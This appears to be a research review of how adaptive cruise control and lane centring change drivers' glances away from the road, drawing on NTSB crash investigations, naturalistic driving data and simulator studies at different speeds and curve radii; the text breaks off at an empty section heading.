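# How partial driving automation changes driver behaviour across vehicle speeds and road curvature

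## What the systems do, and how attention to the road is measured

Partial driving automation combines two driver-assistance systems found in many new cars. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. With both running, the driver may go for long stretches without using the pedals or turning the wheel, but must still watch the road constantly and take over immediately if something goes wrong. Many studies have found that drivers using both systems do more non-driving activities and look away from the road for longer. Far fewer have examined whether the size of these changes depends on speed or road curvature.

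### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the driver does all the steering, accelerating and braking. The car may sound a warning or brake in an emergency, but it doesn't control speed or steering continuously. At Level 1 the car controls either speed or steering, most commonly speed, through adaptive cruise control (ACC). At Level 2 the car controls both while the driver constantly supervises. From Level 3 upward, the car also monitors the road.

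A Level 2 driver must therefore still notice hazards, notice when the system has not responded to them, and act in time, which are the parts of driving that are hardest to observe from outside. In the 2017 Volvo S90, a typical example, ACC can run by itself, but lane centring works only when ACC is engaged. According to *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), the owner's manual states in several places that drivers remain responsible for speed, following distance and lane position. Early lane centring also dropped out often. After a software update in June 2017, a researcher who knew the cars noticed that the steering stayed on in places where it had previously cut out, including curves.

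### Two crashes in 2024

Two fatal crashes show why the driver's attention matters. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph (113 km/h), and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both crashes, and its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), lists distraction and overreliance on the automation among the causes of each.

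The San Antonio crash happened at night on a straight, dry, lit stretch of motorway, at 74.7 mph (120 km/h). In the last five seconds the driver looked at the touchscreen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Ford's monitoring camera raises an alert when the driver looks away for five continuous seconds, but a forward look of 0.2 seconds is enough to restart the count, so the software rated the driver as attentive. Two earlier alerts had sounded, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and NTSB investigators calculated that the driver had spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away.

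In the Philadelphia crash, the camera recorded the driver's eyes as forward for five seconds, but a still image showed the driver holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated the posture in an identical car, the software classed a look at the phone as a look at the road. The car was travelling at 72 mph in a work zone posted at 45. Alcohol was also a factor, with the driver's blood alcohol level estimated at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre against a legal limit of 0.08, so the crash is poor evidence of how automation affects a sober driver. The San Antonio crash is better evidence, although the driver of the stationary car was impaired by alcohol and may have stopped in the lane for that reason.

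These two crashes show how a monitor can miss inattention made up of many short looks away from the road, but not how often such crashes happen or whether they are more common than in manual driving. NTSB asked Ford and the regulator for alerts that add up short glances over time. Euro NCAP, the European car-rating programme, already requires this for its top ratings. The system must detect any look away longer than three seconds, and a total of ten seconds of looking away within any thirty. The driver must look at the road for two seconds to reset the clock. Investigators estimated that the San Antonio driver had passed the ten-second limit.

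Speed and curvature also limit when the Ford's system can be used. Hands-free BlueCruise works only up to 80 mph, on mapped motorways with bends no tighter than a set radius. The hands-on mode works up to 113 mph on most roads with suitable lane markings, again with a limit on curvature. Ford designed the ACC so that above 65 mph it does not slow for a stationary vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving, because signs and bridges can register as stopped cars at long range. The owner's manual does not mention this. The driver's attention therefore matters most at the speeds where the system seems to run most smoothly. By the autumn of 2026, BlueCruise users had covered a billion hands-free miles, according to Dnistran in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*.

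### Measures of attention

A secondary task is anything the driver does that is not driving, such as texting, eating or setting the navigation. The simplest measure is the share of driving time spent on such tasks. Reagan and colleagues had analysts code video of 29 Boston-area drivers on motorways at speeds above 25 mph. Tasks needing eyes and hands took up 13.4, 11.8 and 22.6 per cent of the time in three successive groups. These shares depend on which tasks are counted, and eating and drinking alone accounted for between 2.6 and 4.7 percentage points. A share can rise because drivers start tasks more often or because each task lasts longer, so *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* treats frequency, duration and proportion of time as separate outcomes.

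The other measures concern where the driver looks. Mean glance duration is the average length of a single look away from the road, or at the touchscreen. A long glance lasts more than two seconds, and researchers usually report the share of glances that are long or the odds of one occurring. Eyes-off-road time is the total time spent looking away within a given period. Definitions of this measure also differ. Anderson, Glaser and Klauer (2024) ran their analysis under two definitions in *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways*. One of them counts only the view straight ahead as "on road", so a mirror check counts as time off the road.

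Different measures can give different impressions of the same few seconds. The San Antonio driver's glances at the screen averaged 1.3 seconds and none was long, yet they filled four seconds out of five. A mean can also hide a dangerously long glance. For example, nine glances of 1.2 seconds and one of 3.5 average only 1.4. This matters because safety criteria often use the mean. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (2026) tested Google's Gemini Live voice assistant in the car and judged each task by whether its mean glance stayed under two seconds. The mean was well under that limit for every task.

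### Where the two-second threshold comes from

The number comes from research on manual driving. Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, used video from 100 cars in everyday use around Washington, DC. For each crash or near-crash in which the filmed driver was at fault, they added up the time the driver's eyes were off the road from five seconds before the conflict began to one second after. They did the same for 5,000 randomly chosen six-second stretches of ordinary driving, then compared the two sets.

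They expressed the comparison as odds ratios, which are the odds of an event in one condition divided by the odds in another. Here, the second condition is a driver whose eyes never left the road. Odds differ from probabilities (a one-in-four chance is odds of one to three), but for events as rare as crashes, the odds ratio is nearly the same as the ratio of probabilities.

| Total time looking away within six seconds | Odds ratio for a crash or near-crash | 95% confidence interval |
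|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 s | 1.31 | 0.91–1.89 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 s | 0.82 | 0.60–1.13 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 s | 0.92 | 0.65–1.31 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 s | 1.26 | 0.89–1.79 |
| More than 2.0 s | 2.19 | 1.72–2.78 |

When drivers' eyes are off the road for less than two seconds, every confidence interval for the odds ratio includes 1, so the data are compatible with no added risk. Above two seconds, the odds roughly double. When Klauer and colleagues stopped counting looks at mirrors and side windows as time off the road, the odds ratio for more than two seconds changed only slightly, to 2.27.

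Later writers often apply this to single glances. *Multitasking while Driving* (Ebel, Lingenfelder and Vogelsang, 2023), for example, cites it as a finding about glances longer than two seconds. The original measure was a total, so several short glances can add up to two seconds. The San Antonio driver's total was far above two seconds, although no single glance lasted that long. Two seconds was also just the lower edge of the last bin, which pooled all totals from just over two seconds to the full six, so the table gives no reason to think that risk jumps at 2.0 seconds rather than climbing somewhere beyond it.

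Han, Guo and Klauer (2023), in *In-depth Analysis of Crash Risk Associated with Eyes-off-road Duration*, used data from a much larger recording project, SHRP 2, to estimate crash odds ratios for different lengths of looking away, by type of road control and intersection. They aimed to help set alert timers, but SHRP 2 collected its data between 2010 and 2013, when lane centring was rare.

For partial automation, no comparable risk curve appears to exist. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* describes how long drivers look away around the moment they switch the system off, but those moments were uneventful, so the data can't link glance length to crashes. Crash data are scarce. Conference slides from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), report 157 crashes and near-crashes in the Virginia Tech recordings of Level 2-capable cars from 2019 to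 2023. Dividing these among the five bins above, and by whether the system was on or off, would leave an average of about 16 events per group, including those in which the driver was not at fault. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety has a project with Virginia Tech that will use data from more than 230 drivers to study distraction in crashes and near-crashes with these systems.

Until such results are available, people apply the figure from manual driving to assisted driving. The European Transport Safety Council's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, for example, cites it in an argument about assisted driving. This could overstate or understate the risk. While ACC is holding the gap, a two-second look away from a car that brakes gently may be harmless. But if the system fails to respond to a hazard, a driver who has stopped paying attention to the traffic may need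 longer than a manual driver to understand what is happening.

In two seconds, a car travels about 28 metres at 50 km/h and 67 metres at 120 km/h. The San Antonio driver travelled more than 130 metres during the four seconds spent looking at the screen.

### How drivers adjust

Drivers adapt what they do, including when they look away from the road, to driving demand, meaning how much looking, steering and deciding the road and traffic require at that moment. Researchers call this self-regulation, and Ebel and colleagues follow a scheme that divides it into levels that differ mainly in timescale. Strategic self-regulation covers decisions made over minutes or more, often for a whole trip, such as never using the phone after dark. Tactical self-regulation is deciding within seconds whether to do a task now, as when a driver waits until the road straightens before typing in an address. Operational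 self-regulation happens during the task. For example, a driver who sees brake lights ahead while typing the address may take shorter looks at the screen, or slow down and leave a bigger gap.

Drivers' tactical decisions about when to do a task affect which glances can be measured at the operational level. Suppose cautious drivers don't use the touchscreen on bends. The glances a camera records there will then come mostly from less cautious drivers, or from tasks too easy to be worth postponing. Average glance length could be much the same on bends as on straights, even though many drivers responded strongly to the bends by not using the touchscreen. A study that measures only glances during tasks would miss this tactical response.

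### What an interaction effect is

If automation changes behaviour more on some roads than on others, there is an interaction effect, meaning that the size of one factor's effect depends on another factor. The invented figures below show mean glance durations for four kinds of driving.

| Road | Manual | Automated | Increase in seconds | Increase in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.00 s | 1.30 s | 0.30 s | 30% |
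| Curved | 0.80 s | 1.04 s | 0.24 s | 30% |

Drivers in this example look away for less time on curves than on straights, and for more time with automation than without it. Automation lengthens glances by 30 per cent on both types of road, but by fewer seconds on curves, where glances are shorter to begin with. The effect of automation therefore depends on the road when measured in seconds but not when measured in per cent, and both answers are correct. If the automated figure for curves were 1.07 seconds instead of 1.04, the increase on curves would be 0.27 seconds, still smaller than on straights, but 34 per cent, which is larger. The same four numbers could then be used to report that automation matters less on curves, based on seconds, or that it matters more, based on percentages.

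The choice of scale is often implicit in the statistical method. A model fitted to the logarithm of glance duration estimates percentage differences, while one fitted to raw durations estimates differences in seconds. Studies of long glances usually report odds ratios. An odds ratio of 3 raises the share of long glances from 10 per cent to 25, but from 2 per cent to only about 6. Seconds are probably more relevant to safety than percentages, and distance travelled may be more relevant still. A car covers about 4 metres at 50 km/h during an extra 0.3 seconds of looking away, and 10 metres in the same time at 120 km/h.

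A statistically significant effect of automation on straight roads but not on curves does not show that curves cancel the effect. The data for curves may just be sparse, so that an equally large estimate is too uncertain to be significant. Showing an interaction requires comparing the two effects directly, which generally takes far more data than detecting either effect alone.

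## How speed and curves affect distraction in manual driving, and what automation might change

A car following a curve accelerates sideways, towards the centre of the bend, even at constant speed. This lateral acceleration equals v²/R, where v is the speed and R is the radius of the curve. A simulator study of partial automation included two highway bends, with radii of 640 m and 900 m. At 60 mph (26.8 m/s), the 640 m bend would require about 1.1 m/s² and the 900 m bend about 0.8 m/s². Doubling the speed quadruples the acceleration, as does cutting the radius to a quarter. A study that records curves but not speed therefore groups very different steering tasks together.

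The table also gives the time a car would take to reach the edge of its lane if it kept going straight where the road bends. The times are calculated for a car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane.

| Radius | Lateral acceleration at 30 mph | Lateral acceleration at 60 mph | Time to lane edge at 30 mph | Time to lane edge at 60 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 m | 0.28 m/s² | 1.12 m/s² | 2.5 s | 1.2 s |
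| 900 m | 0.20 m/s² | 0.80 m/s² | 2.9 s | 1.5 s |

Drivers who look away on a bend normally keep the wheel turned, so they have longer than this before the car leaves its lane. But the drift from a small steering error grows in the same way, so doubling the speed still halves the time they have, on straight roads as well as bends.

The formula covers only the steering part of driving demand, not how far ahead the driver can see or what other traffic is doing. Engineers give fast roads gentle curves and drivers slow down for tight ones, so recordings of everyday driving contain few sharp bends taken at high speed.

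### Shorter glances on curves

The clearest evidence on curves comes from simulators. In *Visual demand of driving and the execution of display-intensive, in-vehicle tasks*, Tsimhoni and Green (2001) had 16 people read electronic maps on a centre-console display while driving round long curves of several radii. In separate trials, they measured the visual demand of the same roads by occlusion, which blocks the view of the road at intervals to find out how much looking the driving requires. Visual demand rose with curvature (the inverse of the curve's radius). As it rose, drivers took shorter glances at the map, took more of them and waited longer between them.

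A follow-up by Tsimhoni and Green, *Time-Sharing of a Visual In-Vehicle Task While Driving*, measured the size of the change with 24 drivers who planned routes on a map display. They needed to look at the map for about 12 seconds whatever the shape of the road, but the task took 15.5 seconds on a straight road, 16.5 on a curve of 388 m radius and 19.3 on one of 194 m. The drivers therefore spent roughly 77 per cent of the task looking at the map on the straight road and 62 per cent on the sharper curve.

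Cruise control held the speed at 72.5 km/h throughout, so these drivers only had to steer. Steering demand was enough to shorten their glances, and lane centring takes over that steering. But the gentler curve, with a radius of 388 m, added only a second to the task. At 72.5 km/h, it requires a lateral acceleration of 1.0 m/s², close to the figure for the 640 m bend at 60 mph. If ordinary motorway bends change manual drivers' glances this little, automation can't reverse much of that change, and a study would need a lot of data to detect the difference.

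One test-track experiment reviewed in *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) allows a comparison between steering and speed control. Seventeen drivers read messages on a screen while driving through a zone that the researchers made harder in different ways. The median glance at the screen lasted 1.2 seconds in the ordinary lane, 0.8 seconds when traffic cones turned the lane into a narrow, curving path, and 1.3 seconds when drivers had to adjust their speed to pass a large clock at the right moment. This suggests that steering demand shortens glances more than speed control does, although one small experiment with an unusual speed task can't settle the question.

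The effect of curves is harder to see in everyday driving. In *Driving context and visual-manual phone tasks influence glance behavior in naturalistic driving*, Tivesten and Dozza (2014) used video from 100 Volvo cars in the Gothenburg area. In this naturalistic study, people drove as usual, without set tasks or routes. The video was recorded in spring 2010, with no driver-assistance systems active, and most of the 109 phone tasks involved dialling on a hand-held phone.

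During these tasks, the longest glance away had a median of 1.7 seconds when the car was turning and 2.0 seconds when it was not. "Turning" included junctions as well as curves under 1,000 m in radius. The difference was statistically significant, but it probably overstates the effect of turning. Segments with turning had fewer glances (a median of four, against six), and the longest of four glances tends to be shorter than the longest of six even if drivers behave identically. A fairer comparison is the share of glances lasting at least two seconds, which averaged 8.7 per cent when turning and 13.7 per cent otherwise. That difference was not statistically significant.

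Oncoming traffic had a clearer effect. On rural roads without a central barrier, drivers doing phone tasks looked at the road for a median of 35 per cent of the time when a vehicle was approaching and 21 per cent when none was. Lane centring does not respond to oncoming vehicles, so a driver using it on a rural road would still have this reason to look up.

### Waiting for an easier stretch of road

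Drivers can also respond to a bend by not starting a task. Tivesten and Dozza (2015), in *Driving context influences drivers' decision to engage in visual-manual phone tasks*, studied this in recordings of 1,432 trips and 374 phone tasks from the same fleet and spring. For 275 of the tasks, they compared a five-second window beginning ten seconds before the task with the first five seconds of the task. Curves tighter than 500 m appeared in 20.4 per cent of the earlier windows and 13.8 per cent of the later ones, so some drivers evidently waited for the bend to end. Drivers also waited until after roundabouts and turns at junctions.

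For curves of 500 to 1,000 m, the shares were 9.1 per cent before and 11.3 per cent after, which is not a significant difference. Both highway bends in the table above fall in this range. Drivers may not see such curves as a reason to wait.

The same study compared task starts with all 391 hours of driving. The car was turning at less than 2 degrees per second at 87 per cent of task starts but during only 77 per cent of driving time. At 60 mph, a bend with a 640 m radius turns the car at 2.4 degrees per second and one with a 900 m radius at 1.7, so under this cut-off the first would count as a curve and the second as straight road. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of curves from that of stopping, because drivers started tasks disproportionately often when stationary, and a stationary car isn't turning.

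Drivers were less likely to start a phone task above 120 km/h. Unlike drivers in earlier simulator studies, they did not slow down for the task. Among cars that kept moving, the average speed was 64.7 km/h before the task and 65.2 km/h after it began.

Comparisons like these require data on how much driving takes place on each kind of road. Cuentas-Hernandez, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of road traffic context on secondary task engagement while driving*, examined 271 secondary tasks from the SHRP 2 recordings. About 86 per cent began on straight roads, while 21 tasks began on right-hand curves and 16 on left-hand curves. Without the share of driving time spent on each type of road, these figures can't show whether drivers avoided curves.

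Risteska and colleagues (2021), also using SHRP 2 data, rated visual demand (weather, lighting, surroundings and traffic) separately from the difficulty of controlling the car (road surface and alignment). Drivers were less likely to do secondary tasks when either was high, and Ebel and colleagues report that drivers also looked away less when visual demand was high. The control rating combines road surface with alignment, so it doesn't isolate the effect of curves.

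In two test-track experiments, drivers were less willing to wait. In one, 20 drivers who had learned where a track was easy and where it was difficult could choose when to do tasks such as reading an email or picking something up from the floor. They did not tend to save the tasks for the easy sections. In the other, the experiment with the narrow, curving lane, drivers often held off when a message appeared just before the harder zone, but many then started reading inside it. In the narrow-lane condition, 41 per cent of starts came within the zone and 19 per cent after it.

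This only partly conflicts with the Swedish findings. The track experiments gave people tasks and a deadline, whereas someone driving home can leave a message unread. As Tivesten and Dozza point out, the track where drivers showed no tendency to wait also had no other vehicles, so starting a task at a bad moment carried little danger. Drivers on public roads did not always wait either, since more than one in eight phone tasks overlapped with a sharp curve in their first five seconds. Still, the experiments are evidence against assuming that drivers will plan around a difficult section they know is coming. There is no conflict over how drivers share their attention once a task is under way, since the narrow lane shortened glances, as curves did in the simulators.

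### Why low speed is ambiguous

In the Swedish glance data, Tivesten and Dozza found that drivers doing phone tasks looked away for longer at low speeds. The median longest glance was 2.6 seconds below 20 km/h, compared with 1.9 seconds at 70 km/h or more. Most of the difference came from the band below 20 km/h, which included only nine tasks. When drivers weren't using a phone, speed had no clear effect on their glances.

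The slower drivers looked away for longer but travelled less far while doing so. A car travels about 14 metres during a 2.6-second glance at 20 km/h, and about 37 metres during a 1.9-second glance at 70 km/h. But looking away at low speed can still be risky. Tivesten and Dozza note that keeping in lane is easy below 20 km/h, but such speeds are common in stop-and-go traffic, where the car in front is quite likely to brake.

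A speed band of 0 to 50 km/h can include very different driving situations. A car doing 20 km/h might be in a motorway queue, where the driver mainly has to watch one vehicle, or on a city street, with pedestrians, parked cars and side roads to watch. It might also be turning a corner, and a corner of 28 m radius at 20 km/h requires the same lateral acceleration, 1.1 m/s², as the 640 m bend at 60 mph.

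This is a particular problem when comparing manual driving with partial automation. Suppose drivers use ACC and lane centring at low speed mostly in motorway queues, while most slow manual driving is in towns. Drivers with the systems on would then look away for longer partly because they were in queues. Automation would appear to have a large effect at low speed even if switching the systems on changed nothing.

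### Three predictions for curves

In 2022, Ebel and colleagues noted that nobody had yet examined in detail how the effects of automation, speed and curvature depend on one another. Evidence from manual driving isn't enough to answer this question, because it fits several explanations of why drivers look up on bends.

The table below extends the earlier invented example, in which manual drivers' glances average 1.00 second on a straight and 0.80 seconds on a bend, and automation raises the average on the straight to 1.30 seconds.

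| What automation does on the bend | Glance with automation | Increase in seconds | Increase in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes steering work, so the effect grows | 1.20 s | 0.40 s | 50% |
| Makes drivers wary of its limits, so the effect shrinks | 0.88 s | 0.08 s | 10% |
| Lengthens glances by a constant proportion | 1.04 s | 0.24 s | 30% |

Automation might increase distraction more on bends than on straights because it reduces the need to steer. Manual drivers look up on a curve because they have to keep correcting the car's path. With lane centring making those corrections, they would have less reason to look up, and their glances away from the road could become almost as long as on a straight. The simulator and narrow-lane results support the premise that steering demand shortens these glances. The argument is weaker, though, because drivers also look round a bend to see what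 is coming, and they still have to do this with lane centring.

Ebel and colleagues made a similar argument when interpreting their results. They suggested that drivers recognise what lane centring adds to ACC on curves and seem to trust it. They offered this explanation after the fact, having asked beforehand whether the effect of automation varies between driving situations without predicting a direction.

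The opposite prediction depends on drivers having noticed the system's limits. Someone who has felt the steering cut out on a bend has good reason to watch the next one closely, and drivers' tendency to switch the systems off on curves is consistent with such wariness. But an owner whose lane centring has handled every bend for a year may not be so cautious, even if the manual lists curves among the system's limits. A University of Toronto team predicted a smaller effect on curves before analysing simulator data, chiefly because drivers must monitor the road at all times, though that duty applies on straights as well.

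If automation lengthens glances by the same proportion on bends as on straight roads, its effect on bends needs no special explanation. Automation might make drivers more willing to look away and bends might make them less willing, with each multiplying glance length by its own factor. This baseline comes from the arithmetic of percentages, and no published study appears to have proposed it as a prediction. It is useful because models of the logarithm of glance duration, such as the one Ebel and colleagues fitted, test for departures from it.

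### What data would separate them

Comparing manual driving with partial automation can show whether automation's effect on distraction grows or shrinks on curves, but not why. Adding a condition with only adaptive cruise control (ACC) would help explain the change, because the driver still steers. If relief from steering is the cause, the difference in distraction between ACC alone and partial automation should grow as lateral acceleration (v²/R) rises, while the difference between manual driving and ACC alone should stay about the same. If ACC alone also had a larger effect on curves, steering relief could not be the whole explanation.

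To test for wariness, researchers would need to know what each driver has experienced. Drivers whose lane centring has failed on curves should lengthen their glances less there than drivers with reliable systems. A change like the 2017 Volvo update, which stopped the steering cutting out on some curves, could provide a test. If drivers had been watching those curves because they distrusted the system, their glances should have grown longer in the months after the update as they learned that the steering no longer cut out.

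A constant proportion is the hardest of the three to establish, because the estimates would have to be precise enough to rule out any sizeable difference between the percentage increases on straights and on bends. Failing to find an interaction wouldn't be enough. Even with precise estimates, steering relief and wariness might be cancelling each other out. Comparing drivers with different experience of failures, or including a condition with ACC alone, would help to reveal any such cancellation.

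All of these tests need to compare the same drivers on the same bends with the systems on and off. They also need the radius and speed, because "curved" could cover lateral accelerations from 0.3 to 3 m/s². Bends that require 2 m/s² or more would be the most informative, judging by how little effect the 388 m curve had in the simulator. However, some systems may not work on bends that sharp at those speeds.

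Researchers would also have to record where drivers switched the automation off, because the remaining data on automated driving in bends would come disproportionately from easy bends and drivers who trust the system. They should also count how many tasks drivers begin per kilometre of bend in manual and automated driving, since glance length alone would not reveal a change in how often drivers postpone tasks.

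### The same arguments applied to speed

The driving work that automation saves depends on speed. ACC saves the most pedal work in a queue, where a manual driver constantly brakes and pulls away. Lane centring saves the most urgent steering work at high speed, where a small error takes the car out of its lane soonest. If having less work lengthens drivers' glances, ACC alone should have a large effect in queues, and adding lane centring should matter most on fast roads. However, the speed-control task on the test track did not shorten glances, so taking over the pedals may not lengthen them much.

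If drivers believe that a failure at 120 km/h leaves them less time to react and does more harm, their wariness would make the effect shrink as speed rises. But they can allow only for dangers they know about. Ford's owner's manual, for example, does not mention that at high speed the ACC may not slow for a stationary vehicle.

If automation lengthened glances away from the road by the same percentage at every speed, the extra distance travelled without looking would still grow with speed, unless glances in manual driving shortened enough at higher speeds to offset it.

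These predictions for speed extend the arguments about curves, and published authors have not made them. To test them, researchers would have to separate speed from the type of road. They could follow drivers along one straight stretch of motorway in a queue and in free-flowing traffic, with the systems on and off, and analyse city streets separately. They would need free-flowing traffic at a range of speeds, say 80 to 120 km/h, and data on the gap to the car ahead. They should compare each driver's behaviour across conditions, because people who choose to drive at 120 km/h may also differ from slower drivers in how readily they pick up a phone.

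## Driving simulator experiments

### Automating steering or speed

In *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving*, Carsten, Lai and colleagues (2012) automated steering and speed control separately in a simulator to see whether the two tasks hold drivers' attention equally well. Forty-nine people drove the same 88.5 km of simulated motorway three times, at about 70 mph (113 km/h), taking around 45 minutes each time. The first drive was manual. In the second, 25 drivers had ACC alone and 24 had lane centring alone. In the third, everyone had both.

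The researchers offered magazines, puzzles, snacks, a radio and a DVD player, and let drivers decide whether and when to use them. They told drivers that the systems were completely reliable, but asked them to drive as carefully as they would on a real road. The table shows the average share of the journey with a DVD playing.

| System in the second drive | First drive (manual) | Second drive (one system) | Third drive (both systems) |
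|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | 3.5% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Lane centring | 1.6% | 18.0% | 43.7% |

ACC alone left DVD watching almost unchanged, while lane centring alone increased it a great deal. Eating also increased more with lane centring, from 3 instances in the first drive to 22 in the second, compared with an increase from 9 to 17 with ACC.

Carsten and colleagues attribute the difference to how far ahead drivers must look for each task. On an open motorway, drivers can hold a speed by correcting small deviations after they appear. To steer, they have to read the road in advance, and they know that a small error in direction soon takes the car out of its lane. Similarly, in a 1997 simulator experiment that Carsten and colleagues review, Young and Stanton found that automatic steering reduced workload but ACC alone did not.

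The evidence for a difference between the two systems is weaker than it looks in the table. In the second drive, the gap in DVD watching between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Drivers in both groups also looked less at the centre of the road once they had one system, and the drop, measured in standard deviations between drivers, was slightly larger with ACC (0.65 against 0.50). There was usually no car in front, so ACC had little to do. In heavy traffic it would save the driver more work and might affect attention more.

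About 65 per cent of this motorway consisted of bends, with radii of 750 or 1,000 m. At 70 mph these require a lateral acceleration of 1.0 to 1.3 m/s², similar to that on the gentler bends discussed earlier. Drivers were therefore willing to watch films on a mostly curved road, as long as the car steered. However, Carsten and colleagues did not compare the bends with the straights, so we can't tell from their results whether drivers watched less on the bends.

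### Crossing automation with road curvature

A University of Toronto laboratory has made that comparison, using drivers from two earlier experiments. He and Donmez (2019), in *The Influence of Driving Experience on Distraction Engagement in Automated Vehicles*, first compared the drivers without regard to curvature. People drove manually in one experiment, and different people drove with ACC and lane centring in the other. In each experiment, sixteen drivers had a secondary task. Eight were novices, who had held a licence for less than three years and driven under 10,000 km in the past year. The other eight had held a full licence for at least eight years and driven more than 20,000 km in the past year.

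The task resembled searching for a song on a touchscreen. A tablet beside the dashboard showed a list of ten three-word phrases, two at a time, and drivers scrolled through it to find the one with "Discover" as its first word, "Project" as its second or "Missions" as its third. For example, "Discover Missions Predict" was a match, but "Project Discover Misguide" was not because its target words were in the wrong positions. Drivers chose when to start each search and could look away at any point.

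Across all roads in the experiments, the rate of long glances was 197 per cent higher with automation (95% confidence interval 54 to 473 per cent). According to the statistical model's coefficients, the rate rose from about 2.5 to 5.7 long glances a minute for novices, and from 0.7 to 2.8 for experienced drivers. The share of time drivers spent looking at the tablet rose by 14 percentage points.

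In 2022 the laboratory published a second analysis, which split the highway driving into bends and straights. Each driver had completed two highway drives at a speed limit of 60 mph, one with the 640 m (2,100 ft) bend from the earlier example and the other with the 900 m (2,950 ft) bend. The researchers took 30 seconds of glances from each bend and 30 seconds from a nearby straight, for a total of one minute on bends and one minute on straights per driver.

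They analysed the glances with quantile regression, which estimates how a chosen percentile changes from one condition to another, whereas ordinary regression estimates how the mean changes. The 85th percentile, for example, is the duration that 15 per cent of glances exceed. Quantile regression estimates it by finding the value with the smallest total penalty, where each second by which a glance exceeds the value adds 0.85 and each second by which a glance falls short adds 0.15. Raising the value lowers the total as long as more than 15 per cent of glances are longer than it, so the total is smallest when 15 per cent are longer.

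The 85th percentile of glance duration shows long glances that may not be apparent from the mean. If it is above two seconds, more than 15 per cent of glances last longer than that. The Toronto team also estimated the 15th percentile and the median to see whether automation lengthened all glances or mainly the longest.

The model starts from novices driving manually on a straight, whose 85th percentile was 2,231 milliseconds, and adds or subtracts an amount for each difference from that condition. For experienced drivers using automation on a bend, it adds 2,554 for automation and subtracts 715 for experience and 573 for the bend. The interaction terms then add 343 for automation on a bend and 432 for experience on a bend, and subtract 1,575 for experience combined with automation and 687 for all three together, giving 2,010 milliseconds. The same arithmetic gives the other figures in this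 table.

| Drivers | Road | Manual | Automated | Increase in seconds | Increase in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Straight | 2.2 s | 4.8 s | 2.6 s | 114% |
| Novice | Curved | 1.7 s | 4.6 s | 2.9 s | 175% |
| Experienced | Straight | 1.5 s | 2.5 s | 1.0 s | 65% |
| Experienced | Curved | 1.4 s | 2.0 s | 0.6 s | 46% |

Novices driving manually shortened their longer glances by more than half a second on bends, consistent with Tsimhoni and Green's results for manual steering. With automation, they barely shortened these glances, and 15 per cent of their glances on bends lasted more than 4.6 seconds, long enough to travel over 120 metres. Experienced drivers shortened their longer glances on bends by half a second when using automation, but hardly at all when driving manually.

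The effect of automation was larger on bends for novices and smaller on bends for experienced drivers, whether measured in seconds or as a percentage. The novices' pattern fits the steering-relief explanation, while the experienced drivers' pattern fits wariness better, although nothing in the experiment gave them reason to distrust the steering on bends. The lane centring handled both bends without help, and the researchers had not mentioned curves when they described the system's limits. The only failure drivers had met in practice was of ACC behind a hard-braking car.

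### How much the Toronto result can bear

The two-way interaction between road alignment and automation was not credible at any of the three percentiles. The estimates were 0.14, 0.30 and 0.34 seconds, and all three 95% credible intervals (ranges with a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the model and the data) included zero. These estimates describe novices only, because the model also includes a three-way interaction with driver experience. At the 85th percentile, the estimate for experienced drivers is 0.34 minus 0.69, or about −0.34 seconds. The estimates for the two groups almost exactly cancel out, so an analysis that ignored experience would have found no sign that curvature changes the effect of automation.

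The three-way interaction with experience was credible at the 85th percentile, with an interval from −1.27 to −0.06 seconds. At the median, the interval just included zero. This modestly supports the idea that novices and experienced drivers respond differently to bends when the car is steering, but the evidence comes from very few people. At the rates He and Donmez measured over all the drives, a driver would glance at the tablet roughly 12 to 18 times a minute, so the 85th percentile for one person on one type of road depends on that person's two or three longest glances. Novices using automation also differed greatly from one another, so one or two unusual people among the eight could have changed the estimate substantially.

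He and Donmez also used different drivers for manual and automated driving. They finished the manual experiment about four months before starting the automated one, and did not assign drivers to the two at random. The experienced drivers with the secondary task averaged 30 years old in the manual experiment and 37 in the automated one. If older drivers are more careful about looking away, this difference would make automation seem to affect experienced drivers less than it does. The novices averaged about 21, so either age or experience could explain why they differed from the experienced drivers.

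The Toronto team's conclusion that automation lengthened the glances of novices but not of experienced drivers is too strong in its claim about experienced drivers. On a straight, their 85th-percentile glance was 1.0 second longer with automation than in manual driving, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5 seconds. The data therefore can't rule out an increase of one or two seconds, which would matter a great deal for safety. He and Donmez's count of long glances, which used all four drives, gives more reason for concern, because the rate rose for the two groups together and the size of the rise did not differ significantly between them.

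Neither experiment was designed to study curvature. He, DeGuzman and Donmez designed the automated one to test how well drivers anticipate what other traffic will do. The bends were gentle, and with only one highway speed limit, the results cannot show whether speed matters. The effect of relieving drivers of steering should be clearest on sharper bends. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder et al., 2023) gives 3 m/s² as the maximum lateral acceleration that a partial automation system may apply. At 60 mph that corresponds to a radius of 240 m, so a follow-up could use much sharper bends without exceeding the acceleration limit.

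### Where drivers look on bends when the car steers

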